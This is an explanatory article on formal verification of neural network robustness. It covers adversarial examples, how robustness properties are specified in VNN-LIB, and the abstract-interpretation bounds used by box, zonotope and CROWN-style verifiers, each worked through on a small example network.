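# Formal Verification of Neural Network Robustness

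## What it means to prove a network robust

Formal verification of neural network robustness means proving mathematically that a network makes the same decision for every input in a stated set of slightly changed inputs. The network might read handwritten digits, flag malware or advise an unmanned aircraft when to turn. For an image classifier, the set might contain every image that differs from a particular photograph by at most 1% of the brightness scale at each pixel. A proof covers the whole set, including images that are never run through the network.

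Proofs of this sort have long been used for hardware and security protocols, and Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, describe how researchers adapted them to neural networks. For a conventional program, the aim can be full correctness, meaning that the code computes exactly the function in its specification. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls that aim unrealistic for neural networks, because people train them for precisely the tasks they cannot define mathematically, such as recognising a cat. Narrower properties can still be proved. Robustness is the most studied of these, partly because it requires no definition of a cat, only that the network's answer stay the same when the input hardly changes.

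### What a classifier computes

A feedforward network is a fixed function from one list of numbers to another. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits used as a standard benchmark in this field, the input list has 784 entries, one grey value for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image. The numbers pass through a series of layers made up of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the total. The most common activation function in this literature is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU layer with weight matrix W and bias vector b turns an input vector z into ReLU(Wz + b).

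The last layer usually has no ReLU. It produces one score per class, and the network's decision is the class with the largest score. Many classifiers then apply softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities but keeps them in the same order, so the decision doesn't change. Training sets the weights and biases, which are fixed and known by the time verification starts.

### Adversarial examples

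Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, that image classifiers with excellent test results fail on images that look, to a person, identical to ones they get right. The researchers took a correctly classified image x and a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change r such that x + r is still a valid image and the network gives it that label. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used an approximate optimiser, which found such a change for every sample they tried, on all the networks they studied. They called the resulting images adversarial examples.

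For verification, the most important result from Szegedy and colleagues is their comparison of adversarial changes with random noise. On MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable, and accuracy was still 51%. Changes crafted for a particular network, about sixteen times smaller, reduced that network's accuracy to zero. They describe adversarial examples as lying in "pockets" of the input space that random sampling around an image rarely hits. A network can therefore tolerate a lot of random noise and still fail on inputs very close to the original image.

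Linear classifiers, like deep networks, are vulnerable to adversarial examples, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out. The definition has changed little. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input, made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one, for which the network gives a wrong output. Kwiatkowska and Zhang reproduce a dashboard-camera image in which turning a single pixel green changes the classification of a traffic light from red to green, though they concede that the case is somewhat artificial.

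### Local robustness and the margin

The property that rules out such failures around one input is local robustness. Take an input x to which the network assigns class c, and a number ε, the radius. The perturbation set B(x, ε) contains every input x′ whose entries each differ from the corresponding entry of x by at most ε. (Other shapes are possible, but this box is the common choice.) The network is locally robust at x with radius ε if

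for every x′ in B(x, ε), the class of x′ is c.

The property is called "local" because it concerns a single input x. A proof for one photograph of a stop sign does not establish robustness around another.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang's definition of robustness requires c to be the true label of x, whereas the definition in *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) requires only that all inputs in the neighbourhood get the same label. The two definitions differ when the network misclassifies x. For example, a network that labels a 7 and every slightly altered version of it as a 1 is robust under the weaker definition. In practice the difference is harmless, because researchers first check that the network classifies x correctly and then check whether the class can change.

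The definition speaks of infinitely many inputs, and a computer needs something more tractable. Write s_c(x′) for the score of class c at x′, and s_k(x′) for the score of some rival class k. The margin against that rival is

m_k(x′) = s_c(x′) − s_k(x′).

If a tie counts as a failure, the network picks c at x′ exactly when this margin is positive for every rival. The network is therefore locally robust when the smallest margin, over all rivals and all inputs in the perturbation set, is greater than zero. This makes verification a minimisation problem, but the exact minimum is not needed. A proven lower bound on the minimum establishes robustness if it is positive, while a single input in the set with a margin of zero or less, called a counterexample, refutes it.

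### A network small enough to solve by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, one hidden layer of two neurons, and two classes, A and B:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- score of A = 2.5
- score of B = h1 + h2

Class A's score comes entirely from a bias, with zero weights on both neurons. The input of interest is (0, 0), where A scores 2.5 and B scores 0, so the network chooses A. The radius is 1, which lets x1 and x2 each range over [−1, 1], and the perturbation set is a square. (Kwiatkowska and Zhang use a running example that starts with the same two neurons on the same square and then adds further layers.) With one rival class there is one margin:

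m = 2.5 − h1 − h2.

Finding its minimum means finding the maximum of h1 + h2. Each ReLU either passes its input on or returns zero, so there are four cases, and in each the sum is a linear expression.

| Positive neurons | h1 + h2 equals | Largest value on the square | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| h1 only | x1 + x2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| h2 only | x1 − x2 | 2 | 0.5 |
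| neither | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

The margin is therefore never below 0.5. It equals 0.5 along the whole edge x1 = 1, for instance at (1, 0), where both neurons equal 1. The exact minimum is therefore positive, and the property holds. The same calculation with a general radius ε gives a minimum margin of 2.5 − 2ε, so the network is robust at (0, 0) for every radius below 1.25. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call this kind of threshold the maximal safe radius.

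The example is useful for comparing methods for two reasons. First, both neurons are unstable, meaning that the input to each ReLU can be positive or negative within the perturbation set (here it runs from −2 to 2). Only unstable neurons force a split into cases. Second, h1 and h2 can each reach 2, but never at the same input, because h1 = 2 requires the corner (1, 1), where h2 is 0. A method that analyzes the neurons one at a time must allow for h1 + h2 = 4, which would make the margin negative. Checking every case avoids this problem, but n unstable neurons can give 2ⁿ cases, compared with four for the two neurons here.

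### Verified, falsified, unknown

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a stated property of a network. Most current tools take the negation of that property as input. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that each tool in the field's annual contest receives a specification describing a counterexample, which is an input inside the perturbation set for which some other class scores highest. If the tool proves that no such input exists, it reports "unsat", short for unsatisfiable, and the property is *verified*. If it finds one, it reports "sat", and the property is *falsified*. If it runs out of time or gives up, the result is *unknown*.

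A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as verified. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches one of the two definite answers. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound, but it is hard to be sound and still settle many properties. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-way trade-off between soundness, completeness and finishing in reasonable time, and observes that recent tools commonly give up completeness. This survey uses "complete" to mean that a verifier raises no false alarms, a usage that still appears elsewhere. The trade-off has a theoretical basis, since *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method is known.

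A counterexample is easier for an outsider to check than an "unsat" answer. Anyone can run the network on a counterexample and look at the scores, but an "unsat" usually comes with no comparable evidence, so the user has to trust the program. When tools disagree, the competition rules put the burden of proof on the one that reports a violation, since it can produce the input. A correct answer of either kind earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

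### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Instead of proving robustness, one can run an attack, a program that searches the perturbation set for a counterexample and takes less computation than a proof. A standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at some point in the set and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the margin fastest, moving the point back into the set whenever it leaves. Finding a counterexample disproves the property, but a failed attack shows only that the points it examined were not counterexamples.

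A small change to the example shows how little that may mean. If class A's score is lowered from 2.5 to 1.99, the minimum margin becomes −0.01, along the edge x1 = 1, and the network is no longer robust. If PGD starts in the left-hand quarter of the square, where x1 is below −|x2|, it never moves, because both neurons are zero there and the margin is flat, so the gradient is zero. PGD also stays put if it starts from the original input (0, 0), since common software sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to zero. Random sampling is also likely to miss the failure. The inputs with a negative margin fill about 0.25% of the square, so a hundred random points will all miss them more than three times in four.

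Restarting PGD from a few other places would quickly find a counterexample in this toy network. Counterexamples in larger networks can be much harder to find. *SoundnessBench* (2024) provides test problems with planted counterexamples and uses a training procedure designed to keep PGD from finding them. Someone who relied on such attacks could wrongly conclude that these networks were robust at inputs with known counterexamples.

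Testing every possible input is impractical. Digital images take discrete values, so their perturbation sets are finite, but if each pixel of an MNIST digit may change by at most one grey level up or down, there can be as many as 3⁷⁸⁴ variants, a number with 375 digits. A proof therefore has to cover many inputs at once.

### The first methods

The earliest attempt to verify a neural network predates the discovery of adversarial examples. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella (2010) proved bounds on the output of a network with three hidden neurons that predicts the position of an industrial robot arm. This is a different property from robustness. The safe range was ±0.35 metres, and the network's typical error was a satisfactory 0.024 metres, but the tightest range they could prove was ±0.575 metres. Whenever they tried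 a narrower range, their tool found inputs that produced outputs outside it.

Work on robustness itself increased only after 2013. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) used an SMT solver, a program that decides whether formulas mixing logic and arithmetic can be true, to exhaustively search a discretised region around an image. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex, an SMT solver with special rules for ReLUs. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons; Reluplex proved properties, some of them robustness properties, of 45 prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft with 300 ReLUs each. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) translated networks whose weights and activations are almost all two-valued exactly into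 Boolean formulas, and determined whether the network was robust for up to 95% of the MNIST images considered. In 2018 Gehr and colleagues used abstract interpretation, an established program-analysis technique that encloses all of a network's possible values in simple shapes, and presented the first sound analyser of this type that could handle realistic convolutional networks.

Meng and colleagues collected 39 verification methods from 2010 to 2021, 36 of which date from 2017 or later. The annual competition began in 2020, and Ladner and colleagues list thirteen tools in the 2026 round.

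## Writing down the property to be proved

A verifier takes a network and a statement of the property, and it treats the statement as given. Whoever writes the statement has to choose the inputs to test, the perturbation set around each one, its radius and the condition on the output. If any of these choices is mistaken, the verifier can produce a valid proof of a property other than the intended one.

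### The inputs

Local robustness concerns one input at a time, so a study starts from a sample, usually images from a test set. If the sample is random, the natural summary is certified accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust at the stated radius. Proposers of competition benchmarks often choose images that help distinguish strong tools from weak ones. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark of small vision transformers (image classifiers built around an operation called attention) that leaves out every image for which PGD found a counterexample in 1,000 restarts, and every image that a simple bounding method could easily verify. If a tool verifies 60% of the remaining images, that figure measures the tool's performance on the selected images, and the network's certified accuracy could be much higher or lower.

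### The perturbation set

For images, the usual sets limit the norm of the change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L0 norm is the number of changed pixels. The box B(x, ε) is an L∞ ball. Other sets are defined by a physical or linguistic cause of the change. They are more realistic, which makes verification harder in ways that differ between sets.

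| Perturbation set | What it models | Cost to the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ ball | slight changes to every pixel | lowest: one interval per pixel value |
| L2 ball | a limited total change, spread out or concentrated | a curved boundary, which linear constraints can only approximate |
| L0 ball | a few pixels changed to any value | an enormous number of pixel combinations |
| Occlusion | something covering part of the image | the patch's position and size become extra variables |
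| Camera motion | a shifted or rotated viewpoint | few parameters, but pixels depend on them nonlinearly |
| Box around sentence embeddings | rewordings of a sentence | low, but most points in the box match no sentence |

Boxes suit verifiers because each pixel has its own interval, independent of the others. Over the box, a linear expression with weights wᵢ can fall below its value at the centre by at most ε times the sum of the |wᵢ|. For an L2 ball, √(Σwᵢ²) replaces that sum and is just as easy to compute. An L2 ball lies inside the box of the same radius, so a proof for the box also covers the ball. But the box is far larger. For an MNIST image, the box's corners are √784 = 28 times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball.

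An L0 set is much harder to verify. A 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 trillion combinations of five pixels (Deng, He and colleagues, *FOCUSBRANCH*, 2026). Bounding the network over all of them at once gives loose results, because the bound on each neuron assumes whichever five pixels are worst for that neuron. Their verifier divides the combinations into groups, bounds the network over each group, and divides a group again if its bound is too weak. With five pixels, it verified 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks, compared with 42.5% for the strongest earlier tool, and 85.9% on convolutional networks, compared with 61.4%.

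The occlusion problem is easy to write directly as formulas for an SMT solver, but *OccRob* (2023) reports that the best solvers could not handle the number of ReLUs involved. It instead combines the occlusion and the network into one new network, which an existing robustness verifier can check.

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) covers camera motion in flat scenes, such as road signs and runways, where a change of viewpoint maps one image onto another by a known formula called a homography. If the camera turns by up to 10 degrees, the set of possible images has a single parameter, the angle, but a pixel's value can go from black to white to grey as edges move across it. The method samples the value at several angles and fits straight-line bounds to the samples. It then shifts the bounds outward to cover the worst possible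 error between samples, which it can calculate because the value changes at a limited rate. An L∞ ball large enough to contain all the rotated images would also contain many images that no camera motion produces, and the network may well fail on some of those. The method assumes that the scene is mostly flat and that nothing blocks the view.

Text cannot be changed by a tiny amount in the way that a pixel can be made slightly brighter. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, describe a workaround in which a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a small network classifies the embedding. To build the competition's safeNLP benchmark, its proposers reworded each sentence in several ways and took the smallest box around the resulting embeddings, in 30 dimensions. Such a box takes little computation to verify but is difficult to interpret.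 Casadio and colleagues warn that usually only a tiny fraction of the points in a verified region correspond to real sentences. A smaller region is easier to verify but contains fewer of the sentences that users might type. A region can also include a sentence with the wrong meaning. In one of their examples, a language model was asked to reword a question about whether the user was talking to a human, and it produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If that sentence's embedding falls inside the verified box, the proof guarantees that the network will misclassify it.

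### The radius

Image radii are usually written as fractions of 255, because digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A radius of 8/255 lets each value move up or down by up to eight levels. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Ladner and colleagues report certified accuracy of 66% at 2/255 and 35% at 8/255. These results come from two networks of the same design, each trained for its own radius.

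Benchmark proposers often set the radius according to how hard it makes the verification problem. For a benchmark on managing power grids, the proposers adjusted the perturbation by checking whether PGD could easily find a counterexample, and they acknowledge that the perturbation does not exactly match physical laws. A radius chosen this way is useful for comparing tools, but it has no particular connection to the disturbances the network will meet.

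Errors are common when converting the radius to the network's input scale. Software typically divides pixel values by 255, then subtracts a mean μ and divides by a standard deviation σ. Subtracting μ moves the perturbation set without resizing it, but dividing by σ rescales it, so a radius of ε on the 0-to-1 scale becomes ε/σ at the network's input. With σ = 0.25, a radius of 8/255 (about 0.031) becomes 32/255 (about 0.125). Colour images often have a different σ for each channel, and therefore three different radii.

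If someone forgets to divide the radius by σ and writes 0.031 at the network's input, the radius on the 0-to-1 scale is 0.031 × 0.25, or about 2/255. The verifier may well report "unsat", but its proof covers changes of two levels per pixel instead of eight, and the output doesn't reveal the mistake. The opposite error occurs when the network file already includes the normalisation as its first layer and someone divides by σ anyway. The radius is then four times too large, and the verifier may find a counterexample outside the intended set.

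The intervals should also stop at the ends of the valid range. A pixel at level 3 with a radius of 8 levels can take values from 0 to 11, since levels cannot be negative. Without this clipping, a proof still holds because it covers a larger set, but a counterexample may not be a valid image.

### Describing the counterexample

Tools take the negation of the property because robustness is a statement about every input in the set, whereas a constraint solver searches for one assignment of values that satisfies a list of constraints. The property file therefore lists the conditions that a counterexample must meet.

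For the example network with radius 1, the conditions look like this in version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the field's common property format. X_0 and X_1 stand for the inputs x1 and x2, and Y_0 and Y_1 for the scores of A and B.

```
; the square around (0, 0)
(assert (>= X_0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))

; B scores at least as high as A
(assert (>= Y_1 Y_0))
```

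A counterexample must satisfy all five assertions. No input does, so the right answer is "unsat". With A's score lowered to 1.99, the point (1, 0) satisfies all five and the answer is "sat".

With more classes, the last line becomes a disjunction stating that B scores at least as high as A, *or* C does, and so on. Separate assertions for B and C would require both to score at least as high as A on the same input, so an "unsat" would not rule out an input where only B does. An error in the input bounds can be worse. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound for even one pixel, no input satisfies the file, and every network passes. Checking that the original image satisfies the input assertions catches this error.

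### ONNX and VNN-LIB

The network comes in a separate file in the ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) format, which stores its weights and a graph of its operations. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that this separation lets a tool verify the same file that runs in deployment. But the meaning of a property then depends on ONNX, which has no formal definition of what its operations compute. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for part of the format, but in 2026 the definition still had no release date.

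Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no formal grammar, and tools accepted incompatible variants of it. It also allowed only one network with one input and one output. To compare two networks, researchers had to merge them into a single ONNX file, so the file they verified was not one that anybody deployed. Matthew Daggitt, one of the developers of version 2.0, announced it on the field's mailing list, *vnn-list*, in December 2025.

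Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and a precise definition of what each property means, which its developers formalised in Agda, a proof assistant. Each file now declares its networks and gives every input and output a name, a shape and a numeric type. The type "float32" means the property applies to the network as computed in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. The type "real" lets a tool treat the arithmetic as exact, which many tools do anyway, and Roy and colleagues accept that the result may then be unsound for the network that actually runs. A file can also constrain hidden layers, or declare several networks and state that two of them are identical, so that a tool can reuse bounds from one for the other. Every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition included a version 2.0 file, though tools used version 1.0 when the newer file contained something they did not support.

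### Local and global robustness

Properties that compare two runs of the same network are one reason for allowing several networks in a file. Global robustness is the main example. It cannot simply require that nearby inputs always get the same class, because any classifier that uses more than one class has a boundary somewhere, and inputs on either side of it can be as close as one likes. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, use a definition that limits the change in an output instead. For every pair of inputs y and ŷ in a whole region,

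if no entry of y differs from that of ŷ by more than ε, then the chosen output differs by at most δ.

In the example network, changing each input by at most ε changes B's score by at most 2ε, anywhere in the plane. The score is therefore globally robust with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2. But the network is not locally robust at (1.2, 0) with radius 0.1, because A leads there by only 0.1 and raising x1 to 1.3 gives B the higher score. The global property still guarantees, even for untested inputs, that wherever A leads by more than 0.2, changing each input by at most 0.1 cannot reverse the decision.

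Global robustness is harder to verify than local robustness because both inputs vary, and they do so over a much larger region. Tools typically use two copies of the network and bound the difference between corresponding neurons. Most research still concerns local robustness.

### Do norm balls describe real threats?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that research on defences against adversarial examples had mostly studied an unrealistic attack scenario. In nearly every paper they surveyed, the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only within a small norm ball. They found no compelling example of a real system whose attackers would need their changes to be invisible. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag. Spammers create their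 images from scratch, so there is no original to measure a distance from.

Norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting an image by one pixel is barely visible, but in a sharp black-and-white image it turns some pixels from black to white. An L∞ ball large enough to include that change includes every possible image. Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading MNIST defence of the time, which was trained to withstand L∞ changes of up to 0.3. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle fooled it after a median of six tries.

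An attacker may not need to alter an image at all. If a classifier has a nonzero error rate, the attacker can submit ordinary images until it gets one wrong. Many defences raise that error rate. The CIFAR-10 network with 35% certified accuracy at 8/255, for instance, misclassifies about 43% of unaltered test images.

Their complaint that better attacks had broken 18 published defences does not apply to verification, because a sound proof cannot fail in that way. Their objection to the perturbation set, however, applies to proofs as much as to tests.

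Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, defended work on small norms as basic research that might later matter for security. The paper also acknowledges that norm balls have a practical advantage, because the correct answer very close to a labelled image is known without asking a person. Researchers originally hoped that solutions to this toy problem would carry over to other kinds of change, but the paper concludes that they seem not to.

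A better reply is to change the perturbation set. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) does this with a generative network, which takes an image and a few numbers and produces an altered version of the image. A small region of those numbers corresponds to a set of realistic changes. The generator is placed in front of the classifier, so a verifier can treat the two as one network. A competition benchmark uses this method for sheared (slanted) MNIST digits. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives snow as an example of a change that would be hard to describe with a simple formula. The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, which may not include heavy snow if the generator wasn't trained to produce it.

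Benchmarks based on physical changes are still limited. MetaRoom, another competition benchmark, covers camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of around 0.00025 degrees, far less than a robot's camera moves in normal use. It also records only the lowest and highest value of each pixel, which turns a movement with one parameter back into a box with 5,376 dimensions. The homography method keeps the link between pixels and camera angle. Durand and colleagues applied it to networks from the competition and found systematic weaknesses to changes of viewpoint, which supports the critics' view that norm balls miss important failures.

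The reply is therefore strongest for disturbances with a few measurable parameters, such as a camera's angle or a sensor's error. It does not help against an attacker who can submit any input, because local robustness is always defined relative to an original input.

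## Bounding a network's outputs by abstract interpretation

Solving the example network by hand meant listing four cases, and n unstable neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases. Abstract interpretation avoids listing them by running the network once on a whole set of inputs. An analyser encloses the set in a simple shape, such as a box, and computes a new enclosing shape after each layer. The last shape contains every output the network can produce on the perturbation set, and usually some it can't. If the margin is positive everywhere in the last shape, the network is robust.

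Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation in 1977 to analyse ordinary programs. Loops cause much of the difficulty in analysing programs, because an analyser often can't tell in advance how many times a loop will run. A feedforward network has no loops, so the analyser needs only one pass from the first layer to the last. Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2023) call this case conceptually straightforward in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*. They study an unusual kind of network that repeats one layer until its output settles, for which the standard treatment of loops gives very loose bounds.

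### Rules that keep the enclosure valid

An abstract domain is a family of shapes together with a rule for each operation in the network. Müller and colleagues call the rule for an operation f sound if, whenever a value s lies in a shape S, f(s) lies in the shape that the rule produces from S. Sound rules can be chained because the output shape of one layer is the input shape of the next. Proving soundness for a fifty-layer network therefore requires checking only a few rules.

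*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the requirement in terms of activations: an enclosure may include activations that no input can produce, but it must never exclude a real one. If the enclosure adds too many, the analysis can't prove anything. For example, an enclosure containing every possible list of scores is sound but useless.

Abstract interpretation of a ReLU network needs two rules, one for the weighted sums and one for the ReLU. Suppose the input z to a ReLU lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU returns z, and if u ≤ 0, it returns zero. In either case the neuron is called stable, and every domain handles it easily. Domains differ in how they treat unstable neurons, for which l < 0 < u, and in how much they record about the relationships between neurons.

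### Boxes

A box stores only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. The lower bound of a weighted sum is the sum of each positive weight times its input's lower bound and each negative weight times its input's upper bound. The upper bound is the same sum with the input bounds swapped. The ReLU rule applies the function to both bounds, so an unstable neuron with bounds l and u gets the interval [0, u].

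In the example network, the inputs to the two ReLUs are z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. On the square of radius 1, both range over [−2, 2], so h1 and h2 each get the interval [0, 2]. Their sum gets [0, 4], which gives the margin 2.5 − h1 − h2 a lower bound of −1.5, although its true minimum is 0.5.

The error comes from adding the two intervals as though h1 and h2 could both reach 2 at the same input. The ReLU rule introduces no error, since each hidden neuron does range over [0, 2]. Albarghouthi gives an extreme case, a network that computes x + (−x). Its output is always zero, but for x between 0 and 1 the box rules return [−1, 1]. These errors build up from layer to layer, so boxes rarely prove much about a deep network unless its training made it easy to bound.

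### Zonotopes

A zonotope tracks how the values of different neurons depend on the same variables. It represents each neuron's value as a constant plus multiples of these variables, which are called generators and written e1, e2, and so on. Each generator can take any value from −1 to 1. For example, the value c0 + c1·e1 + c2·e2 ranges over c0 ± (|c1| + |c2|).

Weighted sums are exact in this domain because the rule only adds up coefficients. In x + (−x), the coefficients cancel and the result is zero. The same cancellation helps when comparing scores. In one of Albarghouthi's examples, the first class scores 2 + e1 and the second 4 + e1 + e2. Taken separately, the scores range over [1, 3] and [2, 6], which overlap, so the larger score cannot be determined from boxes. Subtracting the first score from the second gives 2 + e2, which is at least 1, so the second class always scores higher.

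An unstable ReLU needs an approximation. On a graph of the output y against the input z, the ReLU is a bent line from (l, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u), and the zonotope rule covers it with a parallelogram. Take two parallel lines of slope λ, with λ between 0 and 1. The lower one, y = λz, runs below the ReLU everywhere. The upper one has to clear both ends of the bent line, which means lying at least −λl above the lower line to clear the left end and at least u(1 − λ) above it to clear the right end. Raising λ increases the first of these gaps and reduces the second, so the parallelogram is thinnest when they are equal. This gives

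λ = u / (u − l), with a gap of −ul / (u − l).

The rule then replaces the ReLU by its middle line plus an error term:

y = λz + η + η·e_new, where η is half the gap.

The new generator e_new stands for the unknown position inside the parallelogram. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains that it represents the approximation error and that each neuron approximated in this way adds one such generator.

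For the example network, the inputs are x1 = e1 and x2 = e2. Both ReLUs have l = −2 and u = 2, so λ = 0.5 and η = 0.5:

- h1 = 0.5 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2 + 0.5·e3
- h2 = 0.5 + 0.5·e1 − 0.5·e2 + 0.5·e4
- h1 + h2 = 1 + e1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4

The two e2 terms cancel, and the largest possible sum is 3. The margin is therefore at least −0.5. This bound is tighter than −1.5 but still does not prove robustness.

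Zonotope bounds are sometimes looser than box bounds. The zonotope expression for h1 can go as low as −1, but a ReLU never returns a negative number, and the box rule gives the correct lower bound of zero. An analyser can compute both and keep the tighter bound for each neuron.

### Linear bounds and back-substitution

The smallest convex region containing the bent line is the triangle defined by y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). A domain of general polyhedra can store all three inequalities, but finding the range of even one neuron then requires solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints. Each layer adds variables and constraints to this program.

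Two closely related methods, DeepPoly and CROWN, avoid the linear program by keeping only two lines per neuron. The upper line is the top side of the triangle, and the lower line is y = αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The zonotope's parallelogram is the special case where α = u/(u − l), which makes the lines parallel.

To bound the margin, these methods work backwards from the output, a procedure called back-substitution. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, set it out for a lower bound roughly as follows:

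1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each neuron that has a positive weight by its lower line, and each neuron that has a negative weight by its upper line. The result can only be smaller than the true margin.
3. Each line is written in terms of z, which is a weighted sum of the previous layer. Substitute that sum and collect terms.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs are left, then minimise the resulting linear expression over the perturbation set.

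In the example both hidden neurons have weight −1 in the margin, so both take their upper line, which is h ≤ 0.5z + 1:

m ≥ 2.5 − (0.5·z1 + 1) − (0.5·z2 + 1) = 0.5 − 0.5·(z1 + z2) = 0.5 − x1.

On the square, this expression is smallest at x1 = 1, where it equals −0.5, the same as the zonotope bound. The improvement over boxes again comes from x2 cancelling, which is possible only because the method substitutes numbers at the end.

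The final minimisation needs no solver, because the lowest value of a linear expression on an L∞ or L2 ball can be computed directly from its weights. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) gives a formula that also covers other norms.

The four steps do not include computing l and u, which the analyser needs for every hidden neuron because the lines depend on them. The analyser usually treats each hidden neuron as the output of a shorter network and runs back-substitution on that network. The analysis therefore moves forward through the layers, and at each one it substitutes all the way back to the input.

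### Choosing the lower slopes

The upper line is fixed, since no straight line can lie lower at either end and still cover the ReLU. The lower line's slope α can vary, and the best choice depends on the rest of the network. DeepPoly and CROWN set α = 1 when u > −l and α = 0 when u < −l, which minimises the area between the two lines.

The example network can't show the effect of α, because both of its neurons reduce the margin and so only their upper lines appear. Take instead a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the margin

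m = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1) + 1.5.

The second neuron is stable and equals x + 1, so the margin m is 2·ReLU(x) − x + 0.5 = |x| + 0.5, which is never below 0.5. Back-substitution gives m ≥ (2α − 1)x + 0.5, whose minimum is 0.5 − |2α − 1|. This bound is −0.5 when α is 0 or 1, so the proof fails, but α = 0.5 gives the exact minimum of 0.5.

α-CROWN finds such slopes by gradient ascent. It computes the bound and the rate at which the bound changes with each α, moves every α a little in the direction that raises the bound, resets any that have left the range from 0 to 1, and starts again. Every α in the range gives a sound bound, so the search can stop at any time without endangering the proof. Each round costs at least one more pass through the network.

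(The zonotope rule happens to use slope 0.5 in this one-neuron network and gets the exact answer without a search. But l and u fix its slope once and for all, whereas α-CROWN can use different slopes for the same neuron when it bounds different margins.)

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies where α-CROWN still loses precision. The best slopes would lose nothing at a layer of ReLUs if the layer's inputs could take every combination of values within their intervals, but the real inputs don't. In the example network, the intervals for z1 and z2 form a square with a corner at (2, 2), which the inputs can't reach because z1 + z2 equals 2·x1 and cannot exceed 2. The true set is a diamond with half the area of the square, but the ReLU lines have to be valid on the whole square.

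### What the bounds cost

Müller and colleagues give the order of the number of operations each domain needs for a network with L layers of p neurons. Boxes need on the order of Lp² operations, because each layer multiplies its weight matrix by one or two vectors, much as in an ordinary run of the network. Zonotopes need on the order of L²p³, because each layer can add p generators and so enlarge the table of coefficients. Linear bounds also need on the order of L²p³, because each of a layer's p neurons needs its own back-substitution through all the earlier layers.

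| Enclosure | Lower bound on the example's margin at radius ε | Proves robustness for radii below | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 2.5 − 4ε | 0.625 | Lp² |
| Zonotopes | 2.5 − 3ε | 0.833 | L²p³ |
| Linear bounds | 2.5 − 3ε | 0.833 | L²p³ |
| Exact minimum | 2.5 − 2ε | 1.25 | can be exponential in the number of unstable neurons |

Once the hidden neurons have bounds, one more back-substitution for a single margin takes much less computation. Li and colleagues compare its running time to that of an ordinary gradient computation. This speed makes the repeated passes of α-CROWN practical.

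These orders of growth are a poor guide to actual running times. In one MNIST experiment with 750,000 queries, *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) found DeepPoly about 8.1 times slower than the zonotope analyser DeepZ and 9.5 times slower than boxes. Zonotopes therefore took only about 18% longer than boxes, despite their much worse order of growth. Müller and colleagues consider linear bounds, which DeepPoly uses, typically more precise than zonotopes, so the extra time usually gives a more precise result.

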